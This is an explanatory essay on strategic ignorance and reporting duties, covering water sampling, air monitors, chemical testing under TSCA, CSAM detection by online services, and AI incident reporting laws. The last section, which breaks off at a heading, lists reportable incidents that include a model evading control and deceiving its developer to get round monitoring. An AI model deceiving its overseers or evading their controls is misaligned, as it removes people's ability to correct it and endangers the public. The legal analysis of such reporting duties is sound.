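A utility with two positives in 30 samples could avoid a violation by taking ten more, if all ten were clean. One with three positives in 40 needed another 20 clean samples. The chance of getting 20 clean samples in a row was 67 per cent if coliforms were present in 2 per cent of its water samples, but only 21 per cent if the true figure was 7.5 per cent. A utility could improve those odds by sampling at taps where it expected clean water.

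For a utility that stayed below 40 samples, the limit was a fixed number of positives, so each extra sample could only raise its risk of exceeding the limit. The same rule could therefore reward one utility for sampling as little as the law allowed and another for sampling far more.

Bennear, Jessoe and Olmstead (2009), in *Sampling Out*, examined monthly records from more than 500 Massachusetts water systems between 1993 and 2003. They found that some utilities took extra samples strategically, and that there would have been significantly more violations if utilities had taken only the legally required number of samples. Violations could also be embarrassing. Before the rule changed, utilities had to tell the public about some kinds of contamination that they no longer have to announce, according to The Journalist's Resource.

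A utility with a positive sample has a good reason to take more, which is to find the source of the bacteria. But the systems most likely to avoid a violation by oversampling were also the most likely to oversample, and this is the main evidence that finding the source wasn't their only motive. If it were, they would take extra samples whether or not those could prevent a violation. The two motives are hard to separate completely, because a utility close to the limit also has more reason to worry about its water.

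Taking more samples makes a water test more reliable if the utility fixes their number and locations in advance. *A statistician's view of the U.S. primary drinking water regulation* explains that the rule was supposed to give water only a small chance of passing if more than 10 per cent of its 100-millilitre volumes contained coliforms. Water exactly at that level would pass 22 per cent of the time with 40 random samples, but only 6 per cent with 100. Extra samples undermine the test when the utility sees the first results and then keeps sampling until it passes.

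This is the opposite of strategic ignorance, because the utility ends up knowing more about its water than the law required. Telling it to look harder would make no difference. If it were judged only on samples planned before the month began, it would gain no advantage from extra samples but could still take as many as it liked to trace the problem.

Under EPA's *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations* (2013), which came into force in April 2016, exceeding the coliform threshold is no longer a violation in itself, but the utility must look for the cause and correct it. The Washington State Department of Health tells utilities to finish this assessment within 30 days. Utilities must also do an assessment if they fail to take three repeat samples after each positive, so they can't avoid one by skipping the repeats. The 5 per cent threshold remains, and taking extra clean samples may still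 keep a utility below it, but the utility has less to gain from doing so because crossing the threshold now leads to an assessment instead of a violation.

### Checking the readings from outside

Satellite data can also help show whether monitors are in the right places. Mu and colleagues cite earlier work by Grainger, Schreiber and Chang, who used such data to argue that states choose monitor sites strategically. Keeping monitors out of a dirty neighbourhood would also be strategic ignorance, and it is harder to notice than a shutdown because it leaves no gap in the record.

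Taking the instruments away from local officials may not be enough to ensure accurate readings. China's central government transferred control of monitoring stations from local governments to firms it selected. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) found that local governments then began buying more from the firms assigned to monitor them. Slides of the same title and year, on the same research, report that a monitoring firm's chance of winning a contract from a government it monitored rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5 per cent. After these purchases, reported fine-particle pollution fell by 6 per cent while satellite readings didn't change. The reported improvement was probably not real, though the comparison can't show whether the firms altered the readings or lowered them some other way.

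Other Chinese evidence is more encouraging, because it shows that monitoring can do a lot of good even when some of the response is for show. *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring* found that local governments concentrated on the areas around automated monitors, where pollution fell by 3.2 per cent, much as others clean up on monitored days. But *Informed Enforcement* found that new monitors also led officials to enforce the rules more strictly against local firms and reduced pollution overall.

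Cheap sensors that residents mount on their own walls could fill some of the gaps satellites leave. A satellite that passes once a morning measures the whole column of air above a town, while a sensor measures the air people breathe at street level all day. These sensors are less accurate than official monitors, and EPA doesn't use them to decide whether a county meets its standards. Still, several of them running through a pollution alert could provide an independent record of roughly what a switched-off monitor missed.

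Satellites can't measure water quality inside pipes, so researchers have to look for oddities in the utilities' own records. *Beyond Violations* (Poli, Couleau and colleagues, 2026), a study of Brazilian drinking water, checks whether a provider reported at all and whether it took enough samples before examining its violations. As with the meningitis counts, a record with no violations could just mean that the provider tested too little.

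According to *US drinking water quality*, American utilities must take further action if more than 10 per cent of their tap samples exceed 0.015 milligrams of lead per litre. UMass Amherst's *Questionable Lead Reporting for Drinking Water Virtually Vanished After Flint Water Crisis* describes research showing that utilities became far less likely to report suspiciously rounded lead levels after the crisis in Flint, Michigan, brought national scrutiny. Some may have been adjusting their results before then, and others may just have started keeping better records. Since somebody had run the test, any deliberate rounding to hide a high result was closer to concealment than to strategic ignorance.

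## Chemical makers and the choice not to test

Air agencies and water utilities have to take samples, even if some choose convenient times to do it. Since 1977, American chemical makers have had to tell EPA about serious dangers they discover in their products, but for most products the law let them decide whether to run the tests that would reveal such dangers.

The reporting duty is in section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), which covers industrial chemicals but not drugs, pesticides or food additives. Congress intended the section to address concealment. The EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances* explains that it responded to manufacturers' slowness in disclosing dangers, such as those of vinyl chloride, which caused a rare liver cancer in workers.

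### What section 8(e) requires

A company must report when it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. EPA's *Toxic Substances Control Act Section 8(e)*, a set of questions and answers for companies, defines this as a risk of considerable concern because of how serious and how likely the effect is. The chemical's economic benefits aren't considered. Even preliminary results can require a report, and for the worst effects, such as cancer and birth defects, a company should report without considering whether anyone is exposed to the chemical. For fast-acting poisons, reporting depends on the dose that kills half the animals in a test. If that oral dose is below 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, the company should report it. Between 50 and 500 it should consider exposure, and above 500 it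 needn't report.

The duty applies to companies that make, import, process or distribute the chemical. A contract laboratory that runs a test has no such duty, because its client has to report the result. The Act requires companies to report "immediately", which EPA takes to mean within 30 days, or by telephone at once for an emergency spill.

The duty to report depends on whether a company "obtains" information. According to EPA, the section doesn't compel anyone to search for information, but a company "knows" whatever a prudent person in its position could reasonably be expected to know, and deliberately avoiding information is no excuse. This standard, called imputed knowledge, would presumably cover a manager who leaves a laboratory's report unopened. It is much harder to apply to a test that nobody ran, because even a prudent person could not know the result.

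Employees make concealment riskier. When an employee raises a finding internally, EPA expects the company to tell them whether it reported the finding to the agency and, if it didn't, that they have a protected right to report it themselves. This makes outsiders more likely to learn of a hazard the company found and hid, but not of one it never looked for.

### Wagner's argument

In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, the legal scholar Wendy Wagner (1997) argues that a chemical maker is usually better off not knowing whether its products are toxic. One reason is that somebody who sues over a cancer that developed decades after exposure to a chemical has to prove that the chemical caused it. That takes research, which the manufacturer is best placed to do. If the manufacturer has done none, the victim will probably have no case, whereas a study that found tumours in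 rats would be evidence against the manufacturer. The manufacturer also cannot count on thorough testing to protect it in court.

Some of this uncertainty is unavoidable, because scientists can't poison people to check whether a result in rats applies to humans. Wagner objects to "preventable" uncertainty, which a reasonable investment in research would remove. One or two short-term tests are enough for a basic screening.

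Wagner (2004), in *Commons Ignorance*, extends the argument to regulation. EPA usually needs evidence of harm before it can restrict a chemical, and section 8(e) requires a company that finds such evidence to report it. Under the original Act, EPA also needed some evidence of risk before it could order most tests, and there was seldom any for an untested chemical. Wagner calls this a "Catch 22". EPA partly avoided the problem for new chemicals by listing 45 chemical families whose structure suggested a risk and asking for tests on any new member.

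In Polinsky and Shavell's model, firms test because good results help sell their products. Wagner doubts that this holds for slow-acting poisons. A clean study shows only that a chemical didn't cause a few kinds of harm in one setting, such as cancer in rats that ate it. Customers can't easily check the claim or compare it with a rival's, and competitors who sell the same chemical benefit without paying for the study. A bad result hurts sales even if nobody knows how it applies to people.

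### How much went untested

Wagner's main statistical evidence is a 1984 study by the National Research Council, which estimated how many substances had no toxicity information available.

| Category | No toxicity information |
|---|---|
| Drugs and their inactive ingredients | 25% |
| Pesticides and their inert ingredients | 38% |
| Food additives | 46% |
| Cosmetic ingredients | 56% |
| Other chemicals, at least 1 million pounds a year | 78% |
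| Other chemicals, under 1 million pounds a year | 76% |
| Other chemicals, production unknown | 82% |

Drug and pesticide makers generally had to test new products before selling them, which probably explains much of their better record. But cosmetics didn't need approval before sale and still had a better record than industrial chemicals, so the law isn't the only influence. People may worry more about what they put on their skin.

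Companies tested their high-volume chemicals no more often than their low-volume ones. A full cancer study cost $2 million to $4 million by 1996, but if expense were the main obstacle, companies would be expected to test their best-selling chemicals more often, because they could spread the cost over more sales. The finding fits Wagner's argument, since potential liability also grows with sales, but it would also fit companies that never gave the matter much thought.

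None of this shows that section 8(e) reduced testing. The study covers only one point in time, seven years after the duty began, and companies had sold many of these chemicals untested for decades before that. The duty can't have caused most of the gap, though it may have given companies another reason not to close it. Wagner puts more of the blame on liability and on EPA's burden of proof.

Court records give better evidence of motive. A.H. Robins sold the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women. A California appeal court noted substantial evidence that the company had consciously decided not to test the device before or while selling it. Johnson & Johnson received 150 of its more serious complaints about tampons between 1975 and 1980. The court in another case found that, by the time of trial, the company had run no study on whether tampons were linked to vaginal infection.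 Government scientists took three to four weeks in their second study to isolate the bacteria behind toxic shock syndrome.

These products weren't industrial chemicals, and section 8(e) didn't apply to them. In each case, ignorance also failed to keep the company out of court, and cases where ignorance did prevent a lawsuit may have left no record. Robins did do some testing of the device, on baboons. One died and three suffered a perforated uterus, and Robins never gave doctors the results.

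Products can also go untested because a company is disorganised, even if nobody chose ignorance. Wagner cites a study of nine companies in which so many departments shared the design of a product that managers could wrongly assume somebody else had tested it. Managers also tend to have moved on by the time a slow-acting hazard appears.

### Why some companies test anyway

Wagner acknowledges that companies will pay for research when they would be worse off without it. EPA usually assumes that even the smallest dose of a strong carcinogen does some harm. Research can hardly make that assumption stricter but may lead EPA to relax it, so companies have funded a good deal of work on how chemicals cause cancer. One industry programme concluded that chloroform was safe at higher levels than EPA had assumed.

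A company that avoids testing its product can also lack the evidence to defend it in court. Merrell Dow had done little testing of Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, when parents sued over birth defects, and the lack of tests contributed to its early defeats. Later research suggested that the drug caused such defects very rarely, if ever. Research on both Bendectin and breast implants peaked after juries had found against the manufacturers.

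Richard Pierce, another legal scholar, agrees with Wagner that the liability rules are a problem but rejects Wagner's proposed reforms. Screening tests raise false alarms, and there is always another test that might reveal something. A court that penalised a company for not testing would have to decide how much testing was enough.

The companies that report under section 8(e) do test. EPA's *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment*, a 2026 account of the programme, counts 25,222 initial notices between 1977 and mid-December 2025. In 2022–24 about 35 companies and other bodies sent an average of 552 notices a year. Nearly all came from large and medium-sized companies, mainly because they can better afford toxicity tests. Some companies told EPA that a bad result had led them to run more tests. EPA doesn't say why companies ran the original studies, and rules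 elsewhere may have required some of them.

Companies also agreed to test together when public pressure grew. In 1997 the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), an advocacy group, reported that 71 per cent of high-volume chemicals lacked basic screening data in the major public databases. EPA put the share at about half, and the manufacturers' association put it at about a third. According to EDF's *Industry to Test 2,800 Major Chemicals for Health, Environmental Effects*, the industry then agreed to test 2,800 chemicals by 2004 for an estimated $500 million to $700 million, about $180,000 to $250,000 each. A joint programme solves one of the problems Wagner describes, because companies can't wait for a competitor to pay for the tests.

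### The 1991 audit programme

A missing entry in a public database doesn't prove that nobody ran the test. In 1991 EPA gave companies a reason to search their own files, and they found thousands of studies they hadn't reported.

Companies had complained that very high penalties discouraged them from auditing old studies. The maximum was then $25,000 for each day of violation, so in theory a single study could cost more than $9 million after a year. EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) offered fixed terms to any company that signed up by May 2 of that year:

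- $15,000 for each late study involving effects in humans
- $6,000 for any other late study
- no more than $1 million in total

A company with only animal studies to report would reach the penalty cap at its 167th study, and any further studies would add nothing to its penalty. EPA also warned that it would actively pursue violations by companies that did not take part. At first, a company had to accept that each study it submitted was a violation. In April, EPA (1991) changed the terms so that the company neither admitted nor denied a violation.

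By 1996, 123 companies had settled. The programme brought in 11,000 studies, four times as many as EPA had received in the previous 15 years, according to Wagner. Much of what looked like ignorance from outside was therefore knowledge that companies hadn't reported. The programme couldn't show how many tests companies had never run.

Some companies failed to report results without deliberately concealing them. EPA said they had misread the law. They weighed a worrying result against all the other evidence and decided the risk wasn't real, when the law required them to report the result first. That may have been an honest mistake, or a convenient way to avoid the conclusion that would start the time limit for reporting.

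The companies' complaint about penalties also describes a kind of strategic ignorance. They already had the studies, but senior managers could avoid knowing which ones they should have reported as long as nobody reviewed the files. The response suggests that lower penalties helped, though the threat of enforcement and the clearer guidance EPA issued that June may have helped too.

### DuPont and PFOA

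DuPont used PFOA, a chemical that persists in the body for years, to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. In 1981 its supplier, 3M, told DuPont that PFOA seemed to cause eye defects in unborn rats. 3M later attributed the defects to the way the laboratory had prepared the tissue. By then DuPont had tested the blood of pregnant workers and found that PFOA had passed from at least one of them to her baby. DuPont later found the chemical in local drinking water, and it didn't report either finding to the EPA.

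EPA learned of them in 2001 from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who had obtained DuPont's files while representing a farmer whose cattle were dying near a company landfill. In 2005 DuPont settled EPA's case for a $10.25 million penalty and $6.25 million of environmental projects, without admitting liability. It was the largest civil administrative penalty EPA had ever obtained.

Lawsuits cost far more than EPA's penalty. In a separate settlement with local residents, DuPont paid for a panel of independent scientists, who used data from about 69,000 people and found probable links between PFOA and six diseases, including kidney and testicular cancer. In 2017 DuPont and Chemours, a company it had spun off, agreed to pay $671 million, 65 times the penalty, to settle about 3,550 claims.

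Wagner's account of the incentives fits this case well, because research eventually led to enormous liability. DuPont still did the research, since it had workers to protect and a process to run, but it kept the results to itself for 20 years. It is the company in the worked example that looks and conceals. Together with the audit, the case suggests that section 8(e)'s most visible failure has been concealment. Failures to test are harder to detect, because they leave no results for a lawyer to find, whereas Bilott could find a blood test in DuPont's files.

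### No data, no market

The EU no longer lets most manufacturers decide whether to test their chemicals. Under its REACH regulation, in force since 2007, a company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a chemical a year must register it with safety data before selling it. The regulation's name for this rule is "no data, no market". The data requirements increase at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. Companies that sell the same chemical must share data and costs, so none can wait for a competitor to do the work.

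In the worked example, a company that didn't look risked only a penalty if outsiders discovered the hazard. Under REACH, a company that doesn't test loses its EU sales, whether or not there is a hazard. The rule also removes some of the stigma from testing, since every competitor has to do it. But a company can still stay just below a tonnage threshold, and polymers, which include most plastics, don't need registration.

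By the last big deadline, in 2018, companies had registered more than 21,000 substances. That year the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), which runs the register, found important information missing from about three-quarters of the registration dossiers it checked. It chose many of them because it suspected problems, so the figure overstates the failure rate among all dossiers. A German government review of high-volume chemicals found that about a third of dossiers fell short on at least one requirement. Companies often fill a gap by arguing that a similar chemical has already passed the test. This can reduce animal testing and save money, but ECHA has rejected many such arguments as poorly supported.

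A registration number therefore shows that a company has submitted a dossier, not that the data are complete. The EU raised the minimum share of dossiers ECHA must check from 5 to 20 per cent in 2020. The European Commission has also considered letting ECHA revoke registrations with inadequate data, as part of a wider revision of REACH. It promised that revision in 2020 but hadn't proposed it by the end of 2025.

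Requiring data doesn't stop companies from concealing it either. Pesticides come under separate EU rules that also require safety data before sale. In 2023 the Swedish researchers Axel Mie and Christina Rudén examined 35 studies that companies had submitted to EPA on how pesticides affect the developing brain, and found that the companies hadn't given nine of them to the European authorities. Mie and Rudén could find the missing studies only because EPA had copies.

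The United States has moved partway towards the European approach. Under the original Act, a company had to notify EPA before making a new chemical but needed to submit only the data it already held. By EPA's estimate, only about 15 per cent of notices included health or safety tests. GAO's *Chemical Regulation*, a 2005 report by Congress's auditors, concluded that EPA's reviews gave limited assurance that the agency would find risks before a chemical went on sale.

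Congress amended the Act in 2016. EPA must now rule on the safety of each new chemical before a company can start making it, and must restrict the chemical if there is too little information to judge. It can also order tests on existing chemicals when it needs the results to evaluate their risks, without first showing that they may be dangerous. That removes much of Wagner's Catch-22. But the Act still requires no standard set of tests for every chemical, so most existing chemicals can stay on sale untested until EPA gets to them.

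EPA still has to justify each test order. In 2024 a federal appeals court threw out an order that required makers of the solvent 1,1,2-trichloroethane to test its effects on birds' reproduction, because the agency hadn't put enough evidence on the public record to show that it needed the test. Section 8(e) itself still doesn't require anyone to produce data. EPA planned to publish new draft guidance on the section in 2026, partly to explain when companies should report results from newer methods that don't use animals.

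## Online services and child abuse images: a duty to report without a duty to search

American law gives online services more freedom not to look for problems than it gives chemical makers. A service that knows of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) on its systems must report it, but the same statute contains an express provision that the service doesn't have to search for it.

### What section 2258A requires

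Section 2258A of Title 18 of the US Code requires online services to report child abuse images to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit clearinghouse that passes the reports to the police. The duty begins when a provider has "actual knowledge" of an apparent violation, according to the text reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Reporting requirements of providers*. This standard is narrower than the chemical rule's, under which EPA expects a company to know whatever a prudent person would.

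Under subsection (f), headed "Protection of Privacy", a provider need not monitor its users or their communications, or "affirmatively search, screen, or scan" for signs of abuse. A service that never searches can still learn of some material from users' complaints or from hotlines.

In 2024 the REPORT Act raised the fines for knowingly failing to report. The maximum had been $150,000 for a first failure and $300,000 for later ones, according to the older version of the statute on Zachary Kaufman's website. For services with at least 100 million monthly users, those limits are now $850,000 and $1 million, according to PolicyRisk, and they are somewhat lower for smaller services. In the worked example's terms, Congress raised the penalty for concealment but still imposed none for not looking.

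The REPORT Act also extended the duty to child sex trafficking and online enticement, which includes grooming. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* links the Act to a 323 per cent rise in reports of trafficking and a 158 per cent rise in reports of enticement in 2025. The new duty therefore produced more reports, at least at first. The increase doesn't show that companies looked harder, because they may already have known about many of these cases and had no obligation to report them.

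### How services search

Most searching relies on hashes, short codes that software calculates from a file. NCMEC's analysts review an image or video at least three times before they add its hash to a shared list. A company calculates the hash of each file users upload and compares it with the list, so its staff don't have to look through everyone's pictures. If a hash matches, an employee may check the file before the company reports it.

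An ordinary hash changes completely if someone alters a single pixel, so services also use "perceptual" hashes, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which stay nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses a picture. Neither kind can find an image that nobody has seen before. Google's *Transparency Report* explains that Google may create a hash of newly discovered material and share it through NCMEC so that other services can find copies.

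Searching is voluntary, and fairly few companies take part in NCMEC's hash-sharing scheme. By the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing 12.1 million hashes with 78 services. More than 2,000 services had registered to make reports, but just over 300 made any that year.

End-to-end encryption makes matching much harder. It scrambles a file so that only the sender and recipient, or the owner's devices, can read it. The company's servers can't calculate a useful hash from the scrambled version, so any matching has to happen on the user's device before encryption.

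### What the report counts show

NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025, all but about 170,000 of them from online services. Five services sent more than three-quarters of the total. The table gives some of the larger counts from the last three years, with Apple's for comparison.

| Company or service | Year | Reports to NCMEC |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, all services | 2023 | over 30.6 million |
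| Google | 2023 | 1.47 million |
| Apple | 2023 | 267 |
| Instagram (Meta) | 2024 | 3.3 million |
| WhatsApp (Meta) | 2024 | over 1.8 million |
| Snapchat | 2024 | over 1.1 million |
| Apple | 2024 | 250 |
| Meta, all services | 2025 | nearly 11 million |
| Amazon AI Services | 2025 | over 1.1 million |

The 2023 figures come from the West Virginia Attorney General, who is suing Apple, and the 2024 figures from an opinion column in The Blaze. The Record gives Meta's count for 2025, and NCMEC gives Amazon's.

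Google made about 5,500 times as many reports as Apple in 2023. NCMEC warns in *Data Insights* that its counts show only the level of reporting, not how common a crime is. A service that searches more will report more, so the difference doesn't mean Google held 5,500 times as much CSAM.

The counts have other problems. Fewer than half of the 29.4 million images that services submitted in 2025 were unique, and pictures of one child have turned up more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. Amazon's 1.1 million reports concerned possible CSAM in data for training AI, and they contained nothing that could help police find an offender or a victim. The decline in Meta's report count since 2023 partly reflects a change in how it bundles related reports, although it also began encrypting Messenger by default in December 2023.

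A company can also comply with the duty while telling the police very little, because the statute largely leaves the contents of a report to the provider. More than 10 per cent of industry reports in 2025 didn't contain enough information for NCMEC to work out where the offence took place. In the spring of 2026, Senator Charles Grassley wrote to eight companies about the quality of their reports. The eight companies had sent 17 million reports, or 81 per cent of the total, according to The Washington Times (2026).

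Amazon Photos is a closer comparison for Apple's iCloud than Facebook or Instagram, because people mainly use it to store their own pictures. Amazon disclosed in its 2025 transparency report that searches of the service had led it to report 21,437 images from 3,069 accounts. Outside hotlines sent only 676 notices to the whole company. Few outsiders see what is in a private photo library, so their reports can't replace searches by the company.

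### Apple's plan to search, and why it gave up

Apple has matched email attachments against known CSAM since 2019, but it didn't do the same for iCloud Photos. In February 2020 Eric Friedman, who ran an anti-fraud team at Apple, told a colleague by text message that the company was "the greatest platform for distributing child porn" and added, "we have chosen to not know in enough places where we really cannot say". The messages became public in an unrelated lawsuit, and Pixel Envy's *Tying Together Some Loose Threads* explains the context.

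Insiders rarely describe strategic ignorance so plainly. But the exchange also covered grooming in chat features and other companies' apps, so Friedman wasn't talking only about stored photos. Friedman's explanation was that Facebook put safety first and did badly on privacy, while Apple's priorities were "the inverse". Nothing in the published exchange suggests that Apple was trying to avoid reports to NCMEC.

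In August 2021 Apple announced a system that would have produced such reports. Before uploading a photo to iCloud, an iPhone would calculate a hash of it, which Apple called a NeuralHash, and compare it with a list of hashes of known CSAM. Apple would learn nothing about the matches until an account had about 30 of them. Its staff would then check the pictures, close the account and report it.

The threshold was meant to protect innocent users. Suppose one harmless photo in a million matches the list. Someone with 10,000 photos then has about a 1 per cent chance of at least one false match, so about 10 million people in a billion such users would have one. But the chance of 30 false matches in one account is negligible. Apple put the risk of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year.

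That calculation covers accidents but not deliberate attacks. Within weeks, researchers had extracted the NeuralHash software from Apple's devices and made harmless images with matching hashes. Apple replied that the version they had tested wasn't final and that a second check on its servers would catch such fakes.

The larger objection was that a government could order Apple to add other pictures to the list, such as political posters. Apple promised to refuse, and to use only hashes that child-safety organisations in at least two countries had supplied. But Apple could keep its promise to refuse only if it could resist a legal order. In October 2021 Harold Abelson, Ross Anderson and 12 other security researchers argued that scanning on people's own devices creates risks for everyone, and that determined offenders can evade it.

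Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022, when it also announced optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud photos. In a letter to campaigners in August 2023, Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, wrote that scanning everyone's stored files would create new openings for data thieves. He added that it could lead to demands to search for other kinds of content, and eventually to search encrypted messages.

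### Did the duty to report put Apple off?

A report to NCMEC harms an online service much less than a positive milk test harms a farm. Federal law protects the company from most claims over reporting, and the company can keep operating. But it has to review matches, store the reported files securely for a year and deal with users it has wrongly accused. This could be expensive for a service as large as iCloud, and the company would get bad publicity.

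Apple's 2021 plan is good evidence that these burdens weren't decisive. Apple could have avoided them by doing nothing, but it designed an elaborate system that would have required it to report what it found. It dropped the plan after a public argument about privacy and security, though the duty to report had not changed. The victims suing Apple call its concern for privacy a pretext, according to Law360's *Amy et al v. Apple Inc*. Privacy is also a large part of how Apple sells its products, so sincere belief and commercial motive would have led it to the same decision.

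Encryption explains only part of the gap. Apple can't read messages sent between iPhones through iMessage, but WhatsApp also encrypts messages end to end and still made over 1.8 million reports in 2024. WhatsApp can check unencrypted material such as profile pictures, and users who complain can forward messages to it. When Apple introduced stronger encryption for iCloud photos, it was optional. Apple still held the keys for everyone who hadn't switched it on, so it could have searched their photos on its own servers, as Amazon does.

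Some of the gap comes from the kind of service each company runs. Fox News' *West Virginia sues Apple, accuses tech giant of letting iCloud become hub* points out that Meta and Google run very large social platforms. Strangers can see a public post and complain about it, and one picture can spread to thousands of accounts. But if Apple searched its users' storage as widely as Amazon Photos does, it would almost certainly find more than a few hundred cases a year, so most of its low count must come from not searching.

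### The lawsuits

Two lawsuits have tried to make Apple liable for not searching for child abuse images. In *Amy v. Apple*, a federal case in California, people whose childhood abuse appears in circulating images argued that iCloud was defective because it didn't detect those images. They proposed a class of 2,680 people and estimated the class's losses at up to $32.8 billion, according to a Reuters story relayed by the Chinese news report *躲过328亿美元天价赔偿* (凤凰网科技, 2026). The upper estimate is nearly 33,000 times the largest fine for failing to report.

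Judge Noël Wise dismissed the case on July 13, 2026. Section 230, a 1996 law, protects online services from most liability for what their users store or post, and Wise held that it protected Apple even if the company knew generally that people used iCloud for CSAM. Apple also hadn't broken its duty to report, because it had never identified the images. Wise was openly unhappy with the result and wrote that if lawmakers want companies to search, they must require it. The plaintiffs were considering an appeal.

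The legal scholar Eric Goldman thinks Wise gave too little attention to how such a law would affect privacy. He argues in *Apple Defeats Liability for Not Scanning iCloud Items for CSAM* that forcing Apple to scan private files would give criminals and governments a new way to access them.

West Virginia sued Apple in state court in February 2026, alleging defective design, public nuisance and misleading statements to consumers. Apple moved the case to federal court, arguing that its reports to NCMEC meant it was acting under a federal officer. The US District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia rejected this argument on July 7 in its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) and sent the case back to state court, because a company that merely obeys the law isn't doing the government's work. WOAY reported in *Federal judge rules that West Virginia’s lawsuit against Apple will remain*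 that Apple intended to appeal.

According to Legal Newsline, Apple's main defence is that the state is trying to create a duty to search, which would conflict with both section 2258A and the Constitution. The constitutional argument also matters for other online services.

### When a company searches for the state

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government, and police generally need a warrant to open somebody's private files. The Amendment doesn't restrict a private company that searches for its own reasons. But if the company acts as the government's agent, it applies to the company's search too, and a court can throw out the evidence.

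A prosecution can easily run into this problem, as *United States v. Ackerman*, decided by a federal appeals court in 2016, shows. AOL's software matched one of four images attached to an email, and AOL sent the whole email to NCMEC, where an analyst opened it and looked at all four. In an opinion by Neil Gorsuch, now a Supreme Court justice, the court held that NCMEC was a government body or at least a government agent, and that its analyst had carried out a search without a warrant by going further than AOL's software had.

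The court didn't hold that AOL was a government agent, and other courts have rejected that claim when services searched voluntarily. In *United States v. Richardson* (2010), an appeals court relied partly on the fact that the law didn't require AOL to monitor anyone. Subsection (f) therefore protects privacy and also helps prosecutors use what companies find.

A law that ordered every service to search would remove that argument. Defendants could say that the company had searched on the state's behalf without a warrant or any suspicion of them. If courts agreed, the law might uncover more abuse but make convictions harder, even in cases that begin with searches companies now make voluntarily. This is the strongest legal reason against adding a duty to search.

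It isn't certain that courts would agree, because the Supreme Court has never ruled on such a law. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), it held that the Fourth Amendment applied to drug tests that railways carried out under federal rules, but upheld the tests as reasonable because their purpose was safety. That argument would be difficult to make for CSAM searches, whose results go to the police. Courts can also admit evidence that officials gathered in good faith, which is why Ackerman's conviction eventually stood, but prosecutors would take a considerable risk by relying on that exception for millions of reports a year.

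### Britain and the European Union

Britain has gone further towards a duty to search. Under its Online Safety Act 2023, services must assess and reduce the risk of illegal content. The regulator, Ofcom, has issued codes that call for hash matching by many larger services and by high-risk file-sharing services of any size. A company can use other methods if it can show they work as well. The Act also creates a duty to report CSAM to the National Crime Agency.

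The hash-matching rule in the codes covers content that users share publicly, not private messages. Ofcom can also order a service to use approved technology to find CSAM in private communications, but in 2023 the government told Parliament that Ofcom would do so only where this was technically feasible. British law has no equivalent of the American rule on warrantless searches, so compulsory matching is less likely to endanger prosecutions, although judges can still exclude evidence that would make a trial unfair.

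In the EU, privacy law can prevent a messaging service from voluntarily searching for child abuse images. A temporary exemption has allowed these searches since 2021, and lawmakers extended it once, to April 3, 2026. The Digital Services Act bans any general obligation to monitor users, but it requires hosting services to tell the authorities when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety.

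The European Commission proposed in 2022 to let authorities order a particular service to search, even if it used end-to-end encryption. The European Parliament's position, adopted in 2023, would limit these orders to people or groups under reasonable suspicion and exclude encrypted messages. In November 2025 the member states' governments agreed to drop compulsory searches from their version and make the permission for voluntary searches permanent. Their version would still require services to assess and reduce the risk of abuse, so a company that chose not to search would have to explain what it was doing instead.

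## AI incident laws and what sets off the duty to report

Most of the new laws on AI incidents don't require AI companies to look for incidents, so what a company must report depends heavily on what it chooses to find out. But none of them contains a clause like the one that frees online services from searching for child abuse images.

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The laws cover any general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. Some duties apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 55(1)(c) covers providers of general-purpose models powerful enough to pose "systemic risk". Article 73 covers providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks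 job applicants.

The table compares the knowledge that triggers the duty to report under each law. Its wording comes from Counsel Stack's text of the Californian statute, the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and, for high-risk systems in the EU, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*.

| Law | What starts the time limit | Time limit | Applies from |
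|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | "Discovering" a critical safety incident | 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | A determination that an incident has occurred, or facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that it has | 72 hours | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Facts sufficient for a reasonable belief | 72 hours | January 1, 2027 |
| EU, Article 55(1)(c) | Not specified | "Without undue delay" | August 2, 2025 |
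| EU, Article 73 | Establishing that the system caused the incident, or probably did | Immediately, and within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident | In practice, December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 |

Article 55 has bound companies since 2025, but according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026), the EU began enforcing it only on August 2, 2026. Article 73 formally began to apply the same day. However, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed the rules that define a high-risk system. They will apply from December 2027 to uses such as hiring, and from August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. Until then, Article 73 probably has nothing to apply to.

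The three states define a "critical safety incident" identically, as any of the following:

- theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or unauthorised access to them, that results in death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, through weapons assistance, an unsupervised cyberattack or crime, or a model evading control
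- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happened outside a test designed to provoke it

Only deception can be reportable before anyone has come to harm.

### An odd log entry

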